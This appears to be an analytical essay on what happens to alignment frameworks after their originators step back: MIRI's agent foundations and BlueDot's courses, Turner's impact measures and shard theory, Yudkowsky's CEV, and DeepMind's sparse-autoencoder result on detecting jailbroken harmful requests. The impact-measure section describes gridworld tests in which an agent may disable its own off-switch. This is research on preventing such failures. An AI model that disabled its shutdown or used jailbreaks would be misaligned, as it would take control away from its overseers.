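According to Ngo, the first 2023 cohort began in February. BlueDot had clearly dropped the unit by the June 2024 edition, but may already have done so in the March 2024 edition, so the table gives both lags.

| Possible withdrawal date | What MIRI did | Lag if dropped in March 2024 | Lag if dropped in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | Moved most of its effort to new directions | About 7 years | About 7 years |
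| 21 December 2020 | Scaled back those new directions | 39 months | 42 months |
| 4 January 2024 | Ranked policy and communications above research | 2 months | 5 months |
| 14 June 2024 | Announced that the agent foundations team would leave | −3 months | 0 months |

MIRI did give agent foundations lower priority in 2017, but the courses didn't exist yet, so the seven-year gap doesn't measure how quickly organisers react. The December 2020 date is a mistake, though an easy one to make because MIRI used the words "scaling back" then. A researcher who used that date would report that the course took more than three years to respond to a withdrawal that hadn't happened.

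That leaves the two dates in 2024. January is the better choice because we take the earliest statement that amounts to scaling back, although MIRI did not single out agent foundations then. The June announcement is much more specific, but it came too late to explain the change, because organisers would normally have settled the June course's outline before 14 June.

The result also depends on whether the two paragraphs count as a mention. If they do, the course had neither dropped nor flagged agent foundations by October 2024, so the lag from January is known only to be longer than about nine months. Depending on these choices, the same course could look very slow to respond, very quick, or ahead of MIRI.

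### Why BlueDot dropped the unit

BlueDot's course materials come closest to giving a reason at the start of the two paragraphs. There, BlueDot told participants that most of the course had explored "fairly empirical" research on neural networks trained by gradient descent, the kind of AI that exists today. It added that future systems might not use similar technology, which is an argument for keeping some theory. So BlueDot presented agent foundations as outside the course's focus, not as something its founders had given up on.

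The way BlueDot removed the topic also suggests that it wasn't responding to MIRI. An organiser who was responding to MIRI could have cut MIRI's texts and kept the ones on causal diagrams or side effects, but BlueDot removed the whole unit. This isn't conclusive, since the remaining texts might have made an odd week on their own. The topic was already optional in early 2023, almost a year before MIRI demoted its research.

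Other changes that year had practical motives. BlueDot Impact's *June 2024 alignment course updates* (2024) explains that the organisers cut an introductory week on machine learning partly because participants kept confusing it with their icebreaker session. In *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, Jones (2024) reviewed the results, starting with projects. Half of the participants had completed one, up from 36% in March. A small experiment on a language model is probably easier for a beginner to finish in a few weeks than a piece of original theory, so organisers who judge a course by completed projects have a reason to prefer empirical topics.

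Language models therefore seem a better explanation than MIRI's statements. But the two are hard to separate completely, because language models also influenced MIRI. Bourgon wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of his colleagues more than they expected and made them more pessimistic about the time left. MIRI and BlueDot may have been reacting to the same systems. The January announcement may also have made an already doubtful organiser more comfortable about cutting the unit. Dated drafts of the March 2024 curriculum, or the people who wrote it, might settle this.

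Either way, this case is poor evidence that courses respond quickly when an originator withdraws.

### The objection to removal and the researchers who stayed

The most direct objection to the removal was mild. A forum commenter wrote that they were tempted to create a separate course on conceptual alignment, especially now that BlueDot had dropped agent foundations. The course would be for people who already knew the basic arguments about AI risk, with one weekly session for the readings and another for participants to try out their own ideas.

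But the commenter also called BlueDot's decision reasonable, because slow theoretical work is less pressing if advanced AI is coming sooner, and many beginners would spend the week wondering why they had to learn it. These reasons seem right for an introductory course, but they are weaker for advanced courses, whose participants are closer to choosing a research area.

Some of the researchers moved to other organizations. ALTER (2024), an Israeli non-profit, reported that its sister project had hired Appel as MIRI moved away from mathematical work. During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, an employee, speaking only in a personal capacity, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk at the time" and credited it with ideas that had become foundational to discussions of agency.

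The largest new effort is at Resolution, a non-profit that started in June 2026 under the name Sequent. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) reported that its founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that studies how the structure of neural networks develops during training. Resolution lists Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the debate proposal, among its founders. It has since announced a grant in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, although only part of that money can be for agent foundations.

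Jeremy Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, names Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni as his colleagues on the team. The team plans to continue in the spirit of MIRI's research, with projects on how minds form concepts, when one agent can trust another, and how to give game theory better foundations.

Gillen accepts much of MIRI's argument about time. He thinks this research, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and he generally gives higher priority to delaying superintelligence. Unlike MIRI's leaders, he thinks the theory is still worth working on in the meantime. The team hopes to use AI to speed up the research, which would weaken the complaint that it is too slow, but Gillen isn't sure how much this will help.

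The team plans to hire interns and junior researchers later. Gillen recommends *Embedded Agency*, the first text listed in Alignment 201's agent foundations track, to anyone who wants to understand the team's motivation.

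## Impact measures and shard theory: set aside but not renounced

Turner stopped developing two frameworks that he still thinks well of, whereas MIRI's leaders had lost hope in agent foundations. He worked on impact measures from 2018 to June 2022 and on shard theory from February to December 2022. Because he set both aside without renouncing either, they are a natural pair for comparing how ideas are used in courses and papers after their author stops working on them.

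### How attainable utility preservation works

Turner's attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes changes in what an agent can achieve. Earlier researchers had mostly measured impact as a change in the world itself. A bomb that explodes in an empty desert moves a lot of sand but doesn't disrupt anyone's plans, so on Turner's view it has little impact.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a main reward function, R, and a set of auxiliary ones, which can be random. The penalty for taking action a in state s is:

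penalty(s, a) = sum over auxiliary goals of |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|

Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for an auxiliary goal if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Q(s, nothing) is the same quantity if the agent first does nothing for one step. The agent then maximises an adjusted reward:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) ÷ scale(s)

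The scale is the sum of the Q(s, nothing) values, so the penalty depends on what share of its abilities the agent changes. The designer chooses λ, which sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two auxiliary goals are each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. Smashing a vase lowers one to 4 and raises the other to 11, so the penalty is 6 + 1 = 7. Dividing by the scale of 20 and multiplying by the paper's default λ of 0.67 reduces the agent's reward by about 0.23. The agent will walk around the vase unless the shortcut adds more reward than that.

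If λ is too high, the agent does nothing useful. In most of the paper's tests, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, which also ends the episode. It can't pursue any auxiliary goal after that, so the full penalty of λ applies and the adjusted reward is 1 − λ. When λ is above 1, this reward is negative, so the agent never finishes the task.

### Five small tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, tiny simulated worlds made of squares. In each one, the agent can cause a side effect that its reward function ignores. In the first three, it can push a crate into a corner for good, bump into a person or disable its own off-switch. In the fourth, it earns its reward by saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, but it can then put the vase back to break. In the fifth, it can block a pallet on its way to a worker.

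| Agent | How it differs from full AUP | Tests failed |
|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | – | None |
| Model-free AUP | Compares only one step ahead | Off-switch |
| Decrease AUP | Penalises only losses of ability | Off-switch |
| Inaction AUP | Compares with a world in which the agent never acted | Vase |
| Starting state AUP | Compares with the start of the episode | Off-switch, pallet |
| Relative reachability | Earlier method that penalises making states harder to reach | Off-switch, vase |
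| Standard learner | No penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |

The off-switch is the hardest test. The agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If a single auxiliary goal pays 1 for every step the agent stays on, with a discount rate of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250, while waiting one step and then disabling it is worth 249. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore calculates a penalty of 1 and treats the act as trivial. Full AUP uses a model to compare disabling the switch and then doing nothing with doing nothing throughout. The difference is much larger because an agent that does nothing throughout is shut down and can achieve nothing more. The agent must also count gains in ability as impact, because staying on is a gain compared with shutting down.

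The vase test shows why the choice of comparison matters. If the agent is penalized for differences between the present and a world where it never acted, an intact vase keeps adding to its penalty. So the agent collects the reward for rescuing the vase and then puts it back on the belt.

Full AUP's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent had a perfect model of each world and the tests illustrate particular failures the researchers wanted to avoid. Turner and colleagues also expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their rules for comparison. The table is therefore evidence for those rules more than for the central idea of measuring impact by goals.

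More surprisingly, as few as five random goals were enough to discourage side effects, though nobody had told the agent what a side effect was. Turner and colleagues took this as a sign that goals are correlated, so an action that ruins one tends to ruin many others.

### What Turner thinks of impact measures now

In October 2024, Turner called the suggested uses "quaint" and explained that in 2018 he had expected a longer path to AGI, through robotics and reinforcement learning. He wrote that the low-impact work had not yet mattered for AGI, but he hoped AUP might one day make language-model agents check with him before doing anything drastic. He added that perhaps people could get the same behavior just by asking the agents for it.

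He argued that a robot with a language model would hardly misread a request to clean, but that only addresses misunderstanding. He allowed that the robot might still break things because it predicted the effects of its movements badly, but AUP would be little help there, since the robot would calculate the penalty from the same bad predictions. AUP would be more useful for an agent that understands the request, can foresee the damage and might do it anyway, a concern that language models don't make outdated.

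### Shard theory

Turner's June 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, includes the AUP work. By then he and Pope were working on shard theory. Pope, Turner and colleagues presented it in *Shard Theory*, a series of LessWrong posts that began that July.

Many writers on AI risk ask what *the* goal of an advanced system will be, a question Pope and Turner thought was badly posed. In their account, training builds up many separate influences on decisions, called shards, and each becomes active in situations like the ones that formed it. A toddler who has often enjoyed juice develops a juice shard. When a juice pouch is in view, this shard "bids" for plans that have led to juice before, while other shards bid for other plans, and the toddler's behaviour is the combined result.

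Shard theory explains, for instance, why people tend to care more about a friend they can see. They mostly learned to care about him while he was in front of them, so his presence activates the habit of caring most strongly.

Shard theory also makes alignment look less like an all-or-nothing problem. A system with a single goal that developers get slightly wrong may pursue the wrong thing with all its ability, whereas in a system with many shards, a strong concern for human welfare could influence decisions even if the other shards are imperfect. But this depends on how shards resolve their conflicts, which the theory leaves largely unexplained, and the concern for human welfare won't protect anyone if other shards can learn to override it.

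### A mouse with two goals

Turner moved to experimental work because he wanted to have a concrete effect on a fast-moving field and was tired of arguing on LessWrong. He recalls that the researcher Andrew Critch advised him to do something others couldn't and, when they asked how, to credit shard theory.

His team then studied a neural network that steers a mouse through mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports that when the cheese was moved elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time, so the choice depended partly on the situation.

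The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps to reach it. Shard theory would predict this if the sight of nearby cheese activates a cheese shard. The result is harder to explain if the mouse has one fixed goal, which values both the cheese and the corner and dislikes long walks, because such a mouse should care about the number of steps rather than the straight-line distance.

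The straight-line effect is not very robust, though, and Mini and colleagues were more cautious about it than about the effect of steps. They ran the same analysis on 13 networks trained with the cheese appearing in areas of different sizes. In nine of them, being closer to the cheese in a straight line made the mouse more likely to choose it. Straight-line distance made no difference in three and had the opposite effect in one.

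The researchers also looked inside the main network and found 11 channels that track the cheese. By changing just one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer, they could often send the mouse to a place they chose. This shows that the network represents one of its goals in a form that people can find and edit, but not that larger systems are built from shards. Language models may be a harder case, and Turner himself finds it less obvious what the shards of a chatbot would be.

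The paper follows the first half of Critch's advice but not the second. It thanks Pope for helpful conversations, but its reference list contains none of the shard theory posts.

### Turner and Pope on shard theory since then

In October 2024 Turner still considered shard theory "broadly correct", but he wished he had called it a frame, because "theory" had confused some people. He also wished he had stated its claims as a clear list of propositions, which would have been easier to criticise. The lack of such a list is a weakness, because "broadly correct" is hard to dispute when readers can't tell which claims it covers. He and Pope had underestimated how much work it would take to explain the basic intuitions, so they never got far into the parts he found most interesting.

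He also remained involved with the theory, leading a group of junior researchers called Team Shard and hoping to supervise work on a formal version of it.

Pope was still defending the approach on AXRP in June 2023, six months after Turner had moved on to experiments. He argued that the best way to align an AI is to have it form values through a process as close as possible to the one that forms human values. He compared this to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly, but a person who paints a copy may also reproduce the texture or the smell, which matters if nobody knows in advance which features are important. He doubted that any method could align an AI to an arbitrary goal.

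The host objected that a camera gives finer control over what one can measure. Pope agreed that the analogy fails on this point, but thought nobody had a working alternative to deep learning that would correspond to the camera. His larger assumption is that brains and neural networks learn in much the same way. He bases it on similarities such as that both learn mainly by prediction and, to a lesser extent, from reward. Someone who finds those similarities superficial has little reason to accept the rest of his argument.

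Pope's interview is more than three years old, so his views may have changed since. But it shows that Turner's departure in 2022 was one originator's decision, not a joint withdrawal.

### Where the two frameworks appear

BlueDot Impact's 2023 course listed one paper on impact measures, "Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" by Victoria Krakovna and others, in an optional unit called *Agent foundations*. The paper proposes a different measure from Turner's AUP, so it counts as a listing for impact measures but not for AUP. BlueDot dropped the whole unit in 2024, so the paper's removal is weak evidence of what the organisers thought of impact measures.

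BlueDot Impact gave shard theory an entry in its June 2024 notes on uncovered areas, with hunger as the example of a shard, but gave impact measures none. It kept the shard theory text unchanged in October 2024, although somebody had edited the end of the same page to recommend a review article. In both editions, BlueDot Impact described research on shard theory in the present tense and did not mention that Turner had moved on to experiments, which might have helped readers looking for a research topic.

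However, Turner's account of why he left both frameworks also dates from October 2024. That was too late for BlueDot to use it in June, and probably in October as well, so this isn't a slow response.

A source can also include shard theory work without naming the theory. Turner's post arguing that reward isn't a system's goal belongs to the shard theory series, and its LessWrong score of 378 is well above the 261 for the post that sets out the theory. The listing of Turner's post in Alignment 201 is best coded as a mention of the argument about reward, since a reader can accept that argument without believing in shards.

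In academic papers, AUP has the clearer record. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds an agent with five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task. Nayebi relies on AUP for the fourth and extends it to agents that can't observe everything about their situation. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the AUP penalty for overseeing language-model agents, which is close to what Turner hoped for in 2024.

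Both papers use AUP to keep people in control of an agent rather than to stop it from breaking vases. The off-switch test in the 2019 paper had already suggested this use. Neither paper depends on the household-robot scenario, which is the part Turner doubted and now finds quaint.

### What this comparison can show

BlueDot's notes kept shard theory and left out impact measures, while the reverse is true of the academic papers. This is most likely because AUP is a formula that other researchers can cite, change and prove things about. A course can explain shard theory in a few sentences about lunch, but the theory has no formal version for researchers to build on.

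Two frameworks are too few to establish this. AUP is about four years older, so it has had longer to gather citations, and it had different co-authors. The withdrawals also differ, because Turner thought events had overtaken the original uses of AUP but has said nothing like that about shard theory. Since Turner is an originator of both, the pattern might also reflect who reads his work.

Use of AUP is also easier to trace than use of shard theory, because a paper that uses AUP has to cite a source for it. A researcher looking for papers that use shard theory would have to search full texts for the name and for links to the posts, and could still miss the maze study, whose connection to the theory is clearest from who ran it.

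## Coherent extrapolated volition in wikis and surveys

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the oldest of the six frameworks. Yudkowsky called his essay about it obsolete two days after writing it. In the more than twenty years since, LessWrong and Wikipedia editors have both tried to record what he meant by that, and both got it partly wrong.

### What the AI would work out

Yudkowsky introduces the idea with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is in box B. Anyone who knew this and gave him box A would be doing what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. CEV applies the same reasoning to everyone alive, with much bigger changes than supplying one missing fact.

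Besides knowing more, people would think faster, so they would notice simpler ways to get what they want. They would also be closer to the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but hopes to become someone who hates nobody. An AI that predicted how Fred would feel with less hatred would find that the plan would horrify him, and would leave it out of his volition. People would also have "grown up farther together", which means the AI should predict how they would influence one another, instead of what each would decide alone.

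The AI would act only where the resulting wishes agree, which is the "coherent" part. Wishes would be weighed by how strong and settled they are as well as by how many people hold them, so a strong, settled wish held by 10% of people could cancel out a weak and confused one held by 60%. Preventing something would also take less agreement than making it happen. Yudkowsky imagined an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand. He thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecake. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop safely and visibly.

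Yudkowsky wanted to avoid permanently building a few chosen moral principles into an AI, which he saw as a mistake in other proposals. Past societies accepted slavery, and later generations may be just as appalled by something people now consider normal. An AI built on CEV could discover such errors, including the decision to use CEV if that was one.

### The essay, the plan and the goal

In a later section of the essay, Yudkowsky explains what had changed in those two days. He describes CEV as an *initial dynamic*, a first process for finding out what people would want to replace it with, and contrasts this with a "Nice Place to Live", a lasting arrangement for running the world. He writes, "This essay is already obsolete!" and admits that he had conflated the two when he first wrote it.

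The correction affects Yudkowsky's rules about agreement. A rule that big changes need broad agreement might suit a lasting arrangement, but in a first process it could make the programmers' original choices too hard to overturn. Yudkowsky therefore decided that these rules belonged to the Nice Place to Live, and that the first process might do without them. He added that, for all he knew, he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

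Yudkowsky did not abandon coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In a June 2004 mailing-list post, he was still explaining that humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace the AI with something else. He later restated the idea in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on Arbital, a reference site to which he contributed. There he presents CEV as the ideal thing to do with a superintelligence, provided its builders are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated goals.

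But he also warns there that CEV is not meant for the first AI anyone tries to build. He says that AI should have a limited task, and CEV might be a goal for the second one that everyone on the project could accept. This narrows his position from 2004, when he described CEV as part of his plans if he solved the harder technical problems.

In 2023 he added a note that goes further. It concerns a way of settling disputes between people's extrapolated wishes, which Yudkowsky had borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Representatives of different views bargain with one another, and in Bostrom's original version each has a chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining fails. Thomas Cederborg, who writes about CEV on LessWrong, noticed that this gives enormous power to anyone who wants to hurt others. Suppose 1% of people would create a hell for everyone else, the other 99% would create a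 heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good:

value of the random dictator to the 99% = 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

The 99% would be slightly better off with nothing, so the 1% could demand the whole future in return for not creating hell.

Yudkowsky agreed. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this flaw, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV. He also thought that humans of present intelligence probably shouldn't attempt it, however long they deliberated.

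In 2004, Yudkowsky declared part of the CEV text outdated. He later narrowed the plan but kept the goal. A reader who hears only that he called CEV obsolete will wrongly conclude that he gave up the goal. His later advice is also more useful to newcomers than the 2004 remark, because it affects what they might try to build.

### LessWrong's warning and its removal

LessWrong's editors put their warning just before the reading list, after describing the main problems with CEV. In a copy from June 2025, they wrote, without giving a source, that Yudkowsky had considered CEV obsolete almost immediately after publishing it, and that his essay had conflated an initial dynamic with a Nice Place to Live. The claim about conflation is accurate. But Yudkowsky had called the essay obsolete, not CEV itself, so the editors' wording makes his correction to the essay look like a rejection of the idea.

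The site's older wiki had the same sentences about Yudkowsky. LessWrong's edit log for 2016 to 2023 doesn't show who first added them. It shows that an editor cut most of the page on 22 August 2020 and another restored a longer text on 16 September. A researcher who looked at the page between those dates would have found no warning and could have concluded that it never had one.

The warning misled at least one well-informed reader. In early 2026, a commenter on an introductory guide, citing the LessWrong wiki, argued that any mention of CEV should note that its creator, Yudkowsky, had almost immediately disavowed it. Another commenter replied that Yudkowsky had not disavowed CEV, and suggested that the first had misread his advice against using it for a first AI. The first commenter conceded that "disavowed" was probably the wrong word. The second was puzzled by the wiki's remark about conflating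 two ideas, although it comes from Yudkowsky's own admission in the essay.

The warning was still on the wiki during that exchange, but it was gone from the page on coherent extrapolated volition by 17 April 2026, the date of Habryka's last edit to the page. The exchange may have prompted the removal, but the dates alone can't prove that.

Deleting the sentences removed an accurate claim along with a misleading one. It would have been better to replace "CEV" with "the essay" and add the later advice about a first AI. LessWrong has that advice in a separate entry, which has almost the same name and carries the Arbital text. Readers of that entry see the warning in the opening paragraphs, but readers of the shorter one may never learn that Yudkowsky changed his mind.

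### Wikipedia's version of the warning

Wikipedia's editors gave the warning its own section, "Yudkowsky's later view", at the end of the article. It was there by 1 June 2025, and they probably added it around 17 May, when somebody looked up its reference. In the 1 June version, they wrote that Yudkowsky had come to describe CEV as outdated and had warned against conflating it with a practical alignment strategy. Their only source was the LessWrong wiki.

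The LessWrong page has nothing about a practical strategy. Yudkowsky had conflated the first process with the lasting arrangement, so Wikipedia's editors had kept the word "conflating" but changed what it referred to. By March 2026, they had also changed "over time" to "almost immediately". "Almost immediately" is accurate for Yudkowsky's remark about the essay, but not for his advice against using CEV as a first plan, which came years later.

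A language model may have written the passage. Longterm Wiki saved a copy of the article in February 2026, and that copy has a notice from October 2025 warning that the article incorporates text from a language model and may include invented information. The notice doesn't identify which sentences are affected, and a person could have made the same mistake. Editors have since deleted the whole section.

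Wikipedia's warning was fairly close to the truth by accident. Yudkowsky does advise against trying CEV first, but the cited reference didn't support that, though Arbital's page would have. A reader who checked the reference might have dismissed the warning.

Less careful sources overstate either Yudkowsky's opposition to CEV or what his essay claims for it. The You On AI Field Guide, an online reference, calls him CEV's "most consistent critic ever since" he proposed it, which is hard to reconcile with his calling it the ideal goal. An AI-generated abstract of his essay in an online bibliography presents CEV as a solution to the problem of designing friendly AI.

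### An introduction that gets the substance right

Towards Keeperhood (2026), in *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn*, the guide that set off the argument on LessWrong, reaches CEV in its last section before the conclusion. The author first asks why an AI shouldn't simply copy what people want now, then treats CEV as a placeholder for a goal that nobody has fully specified. The guide doesn't mention that Yudkowsky found fault with his own essay on CEV.

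They do learn that CEV is a complex target, that people probably need much better alignment methods before they can aim an AI at it, and that earlier, less ambitious AI systems might help. This is close to Yudkowsky's later advice. In the comments, Towards Keeperhood agreed that nobody should currently aim for CEV.

| Page | Warning | Where it appears | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, June 2025 | Yes | Last lines before the reading list | Confuses the essay with the idea |
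| LessWrong, 17 April 2026 | No | – | – |
| Wikipedia, June 2025 and March 2026 | Yes | Last section of the article | Misstates what Yudkowsky had conflated |
| Arbital | Yes | Opening paragraphs, with the 2023 note much further down | Accurate, and partly signed by Yudkowsky |
| Towards Keeperhood, January 2026 | In substance only | End of the section on CEV | Accurate, but not presented as Yudkowsky's view |

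Wikipedia's article counts as a flagged mention and Towards Keeperhood's guide doesn't, because the guide never connects its caution to Yudkowsky. Yet the guide would leave a newcomer better informed. A coder should therefore check each flag against the originator's own words and record whether it is accurate, so that a garbled warning doesn't get more credit than a proper explanation of the problem.

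### Arguments that don't depend on what Yudkowsky thinks

Philosophers can defend or attack CEV whether or not its author still endorses it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom pointed out that the proposal leaves many choices open, such as whose wishes to include. If only humans count, the result might be ungenerous to animals and digital minds.

Arbital's reply is that leaving out animals' wishes, if it is a mistake, would correct itself. If people would come to care about animals after enough reflection, their extrapolated wishes will protect animals anyway. Even a minority that cared strongly might be enough, because most people wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a world run by a superintelligence. Including the animals' own extrapolated wishes from the start could make an error permanent, since those wishes might be very strange.

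This reply works only if human reflection leads to good results, and Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that it won't. He imagines a case where 90% of people, even after reflection, would accept a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. As a safeguard, he suggests extrapolating the wishes of the project's contributors and giving them a single yes-or-no vote on the result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's wishes that, given unchecked power, would ignore everyone else's welfare. If the contributors reject that too, the AI shuts down.

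The drawback of the safeguard is that it gives the contributors a veto over what everyone else wants. In 2004, Yudkowsky insisted that programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. A veto is less dangerous than the power to choose the future, but it makes CEV harder to present as neutral.

A reader of the Arbital page doubted that giving everyone alive equal weight is neutral. Someone could argue just as plausibly for counting the dead or future generations, or for weighting people by their current influence. If the aim is to stop people fighting over AI, equal weight may even be a bad choice, because it greatly reduces the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

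People's wishes might not agree at all. Yudkowsky answers that the AI should leave alone whatever people disagree about, such as pizza toppings, and act on the rest. If nothing agreed, he would suspect that the programmers had chosen a silly way to extrapolate. This makes CEV hard to refute, since its defenders can always blame the method. But he also sees a danger in trying one method after another, because the first method to pass would probably be the first whose flaws nobody could see.

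Other philosophical work is relevant to CEV without being about it. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that challenge values by appealing to their evolutionary origins. If such an argument succeeded, it would raise the question of whether wishes extrapolated from evolved values deserve the authority CEV gives them, regardless of Yudkowsky's opinion of his essay.

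Nobody appears to have counted how many recent academic papers that cite the 2004 essay mention its author's warning. Such a count would need to separate papers that present the essay as Yudkowsky's current plan from papers that ask whether the idea is sound, because only the first kind need to mention his later view.

On LessWrong, people now use the term more narrowly than Yudkowsky's proposal did, applying it to individuals. In the April 2026 post *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka discussed what Putin would want after long reflection if he didn't need to stay in power. He argued that even most people with a bad record would choose a world full of flourishing beings, and that this would be far better than a future with nobody in it. One commenter thought that some people enjoy cruelty for its own sake, and rated Putin's control of advanced AI as worse than extinction.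 A commenter on a reply published the next month, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, guessed that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy.

The two sides disagree about what people are like when nothing constrains them, and they can do so without a working plan for building CEV. Habryka still wanted broad representation in any real process of this kind, partly to avoid rewarding whoever races fastest to build the AI.

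## Sparse autoencoders: a measured negative result

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published the scores from a test that sparse autoencoders had failed and announced that it was lowering the priority of research on them. This was clearer than Yudkowsky's remark about his essay, which left readers arguing over what he had withdrawn.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or part of a word. A single number in the list rarely means anything on its own. The usual explanation, called *superposition*, is that the model has more concepts to represent than the list has numbers, so it represents each concept as a direction (a pattern across many numbers), and these patterns overlap. This works as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

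A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo the overlap. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, whose entries are called features. Some of DeepMind's dictionaries had about 131,000 features. The course notes *Sparse Autoencoders* give the two steps:

feature strengths: z = ReLU(W × x + b)

reconstruction: x̂ = V × z + c

Here x is the activation and the columns of V are the dictionary's directions. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or active with some positive strength. Training adjusts W, V, b and c to reduce a loss:

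loss = squared distance between x and x̂ + λ × sum of the feature strengths

The squared distance penalises inaccurate reconstructions, the sum penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. Without the sum, the network could learn to copy x, because the dictionary is larger than the activation. *Methodological disaster zone* explains that this copy would be accurate but no easier to interpret than x. Including the sum means that the reconstruction is always somewhat inaccurate.

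The penalty can also distort the features in a way researchers call *feature absorption*. Suppose the model represents a dog as an "animal" direction plus a separate "dog" direction at right angles to it, each with strength 1 and length 1. An autoencoder that uses both features incurs a penalty of 2λ. If it learns one combined direction for dogs, that feature alone reconstructs the activation perfectly with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. The "animal" feature then stays off whenever the animal is a dog, so anyone using it to detect animals will miss dogs.

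Supporters hoped that a good enough dictionary would provide a readable list of the concepts a model was using, so that they could look for deception in the list instead of guessing at it from the model's answers.

### Laboratory papers and forum updates

The best-known results came from the AI company Anthropic, which published them on its website, Transformer Circuits Thread. In "Towards Monosemanticity" (2023), the company's researchers extracted readable features from a very small language model. They did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in "Scaling Monosemanticity" (2024). In a 2024 working note on the same site, Anthropic's researchers warned that a lower loss is an imperfect guide to whether the features are useful.

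Google DeepMind's team posted similar notes on the Alignment Forum, covering early results, replications and failures that didn't yet merit a paper. In April 2024, the team named scaling up sparse autoencoders and studying their basic science as its two main goals.

AI labs published the main successes in papers, while DeepMind reported its negative result in a forum post. A course organiser who looks only for papers will find the method more easily than the reasons for doubting it.

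### The harmful-intent test

Smith and colleagues chose the task of detecting harmful requests because people cared about it for reasons unrelated to interpretability and autoencoders had a plausible advantage on it. They expected a classifier built on a few meaningful features to be unaffected by accidental patterns in its training data, and so to work better on unfamiliar requests.

The researchers took activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. The 4,046 training examples included harmful requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction. The final test had 3,850 examples from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless variations.

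The score was the chance that a classifier rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect classifier would score 1. The baseline was a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation. It scored 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones.

A classifier that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it was nearly perfect on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team suspected that its autoencoders had seen too little chat during training, but training them further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

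Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of each activation, without limiting how many features it could use. Using the reconstruction instead of the original activation lowered the probe's score by less than 0.002 on familiar requests. With the original autoencoders, the score fell by 0.048 on unfamiliar requests, enough to rank a harmful request below a harmless one about one time in 20. The autoencoder had discarded some of the information the task needed, so choosing better features from the dictionary would not have been enough.

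The comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders. One of the most useful features responded to question marks, which is how the team noticed that only its harmless examples contained questions. The team removed this and similar clues from the data, so the linear probe couldn't learn them. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods can also uncover such clues.

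Smith and colleagues could not tell why the autoencoders had performed worse than linear probes. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary of those concepts would do badly. Or the dictionary may have lacked the right features or distorted them. Researchers might be able to fix the dictionary, but the first problem would be much harder to get around. In hindsight, the team was no longer sure that an ideal autoencoder should beat a linear probe.

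Other tests gave mostly similar results. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the methods on many datasets and found no consistent advantage for autoencoders, even in difficult conditions. They cautioned in their forum post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, that a better reconstruction loss may not mean better performance on useful tasks. Their work isn't fully independent evidence, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both the paper and the DeepMind post. Apollo Research also found linear probes better than autoencoders at detecting deception in AI systems. Anthropic researchers, however, found autoencoders slightly better at spotting biology-related misuse.

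### What the test may have missed

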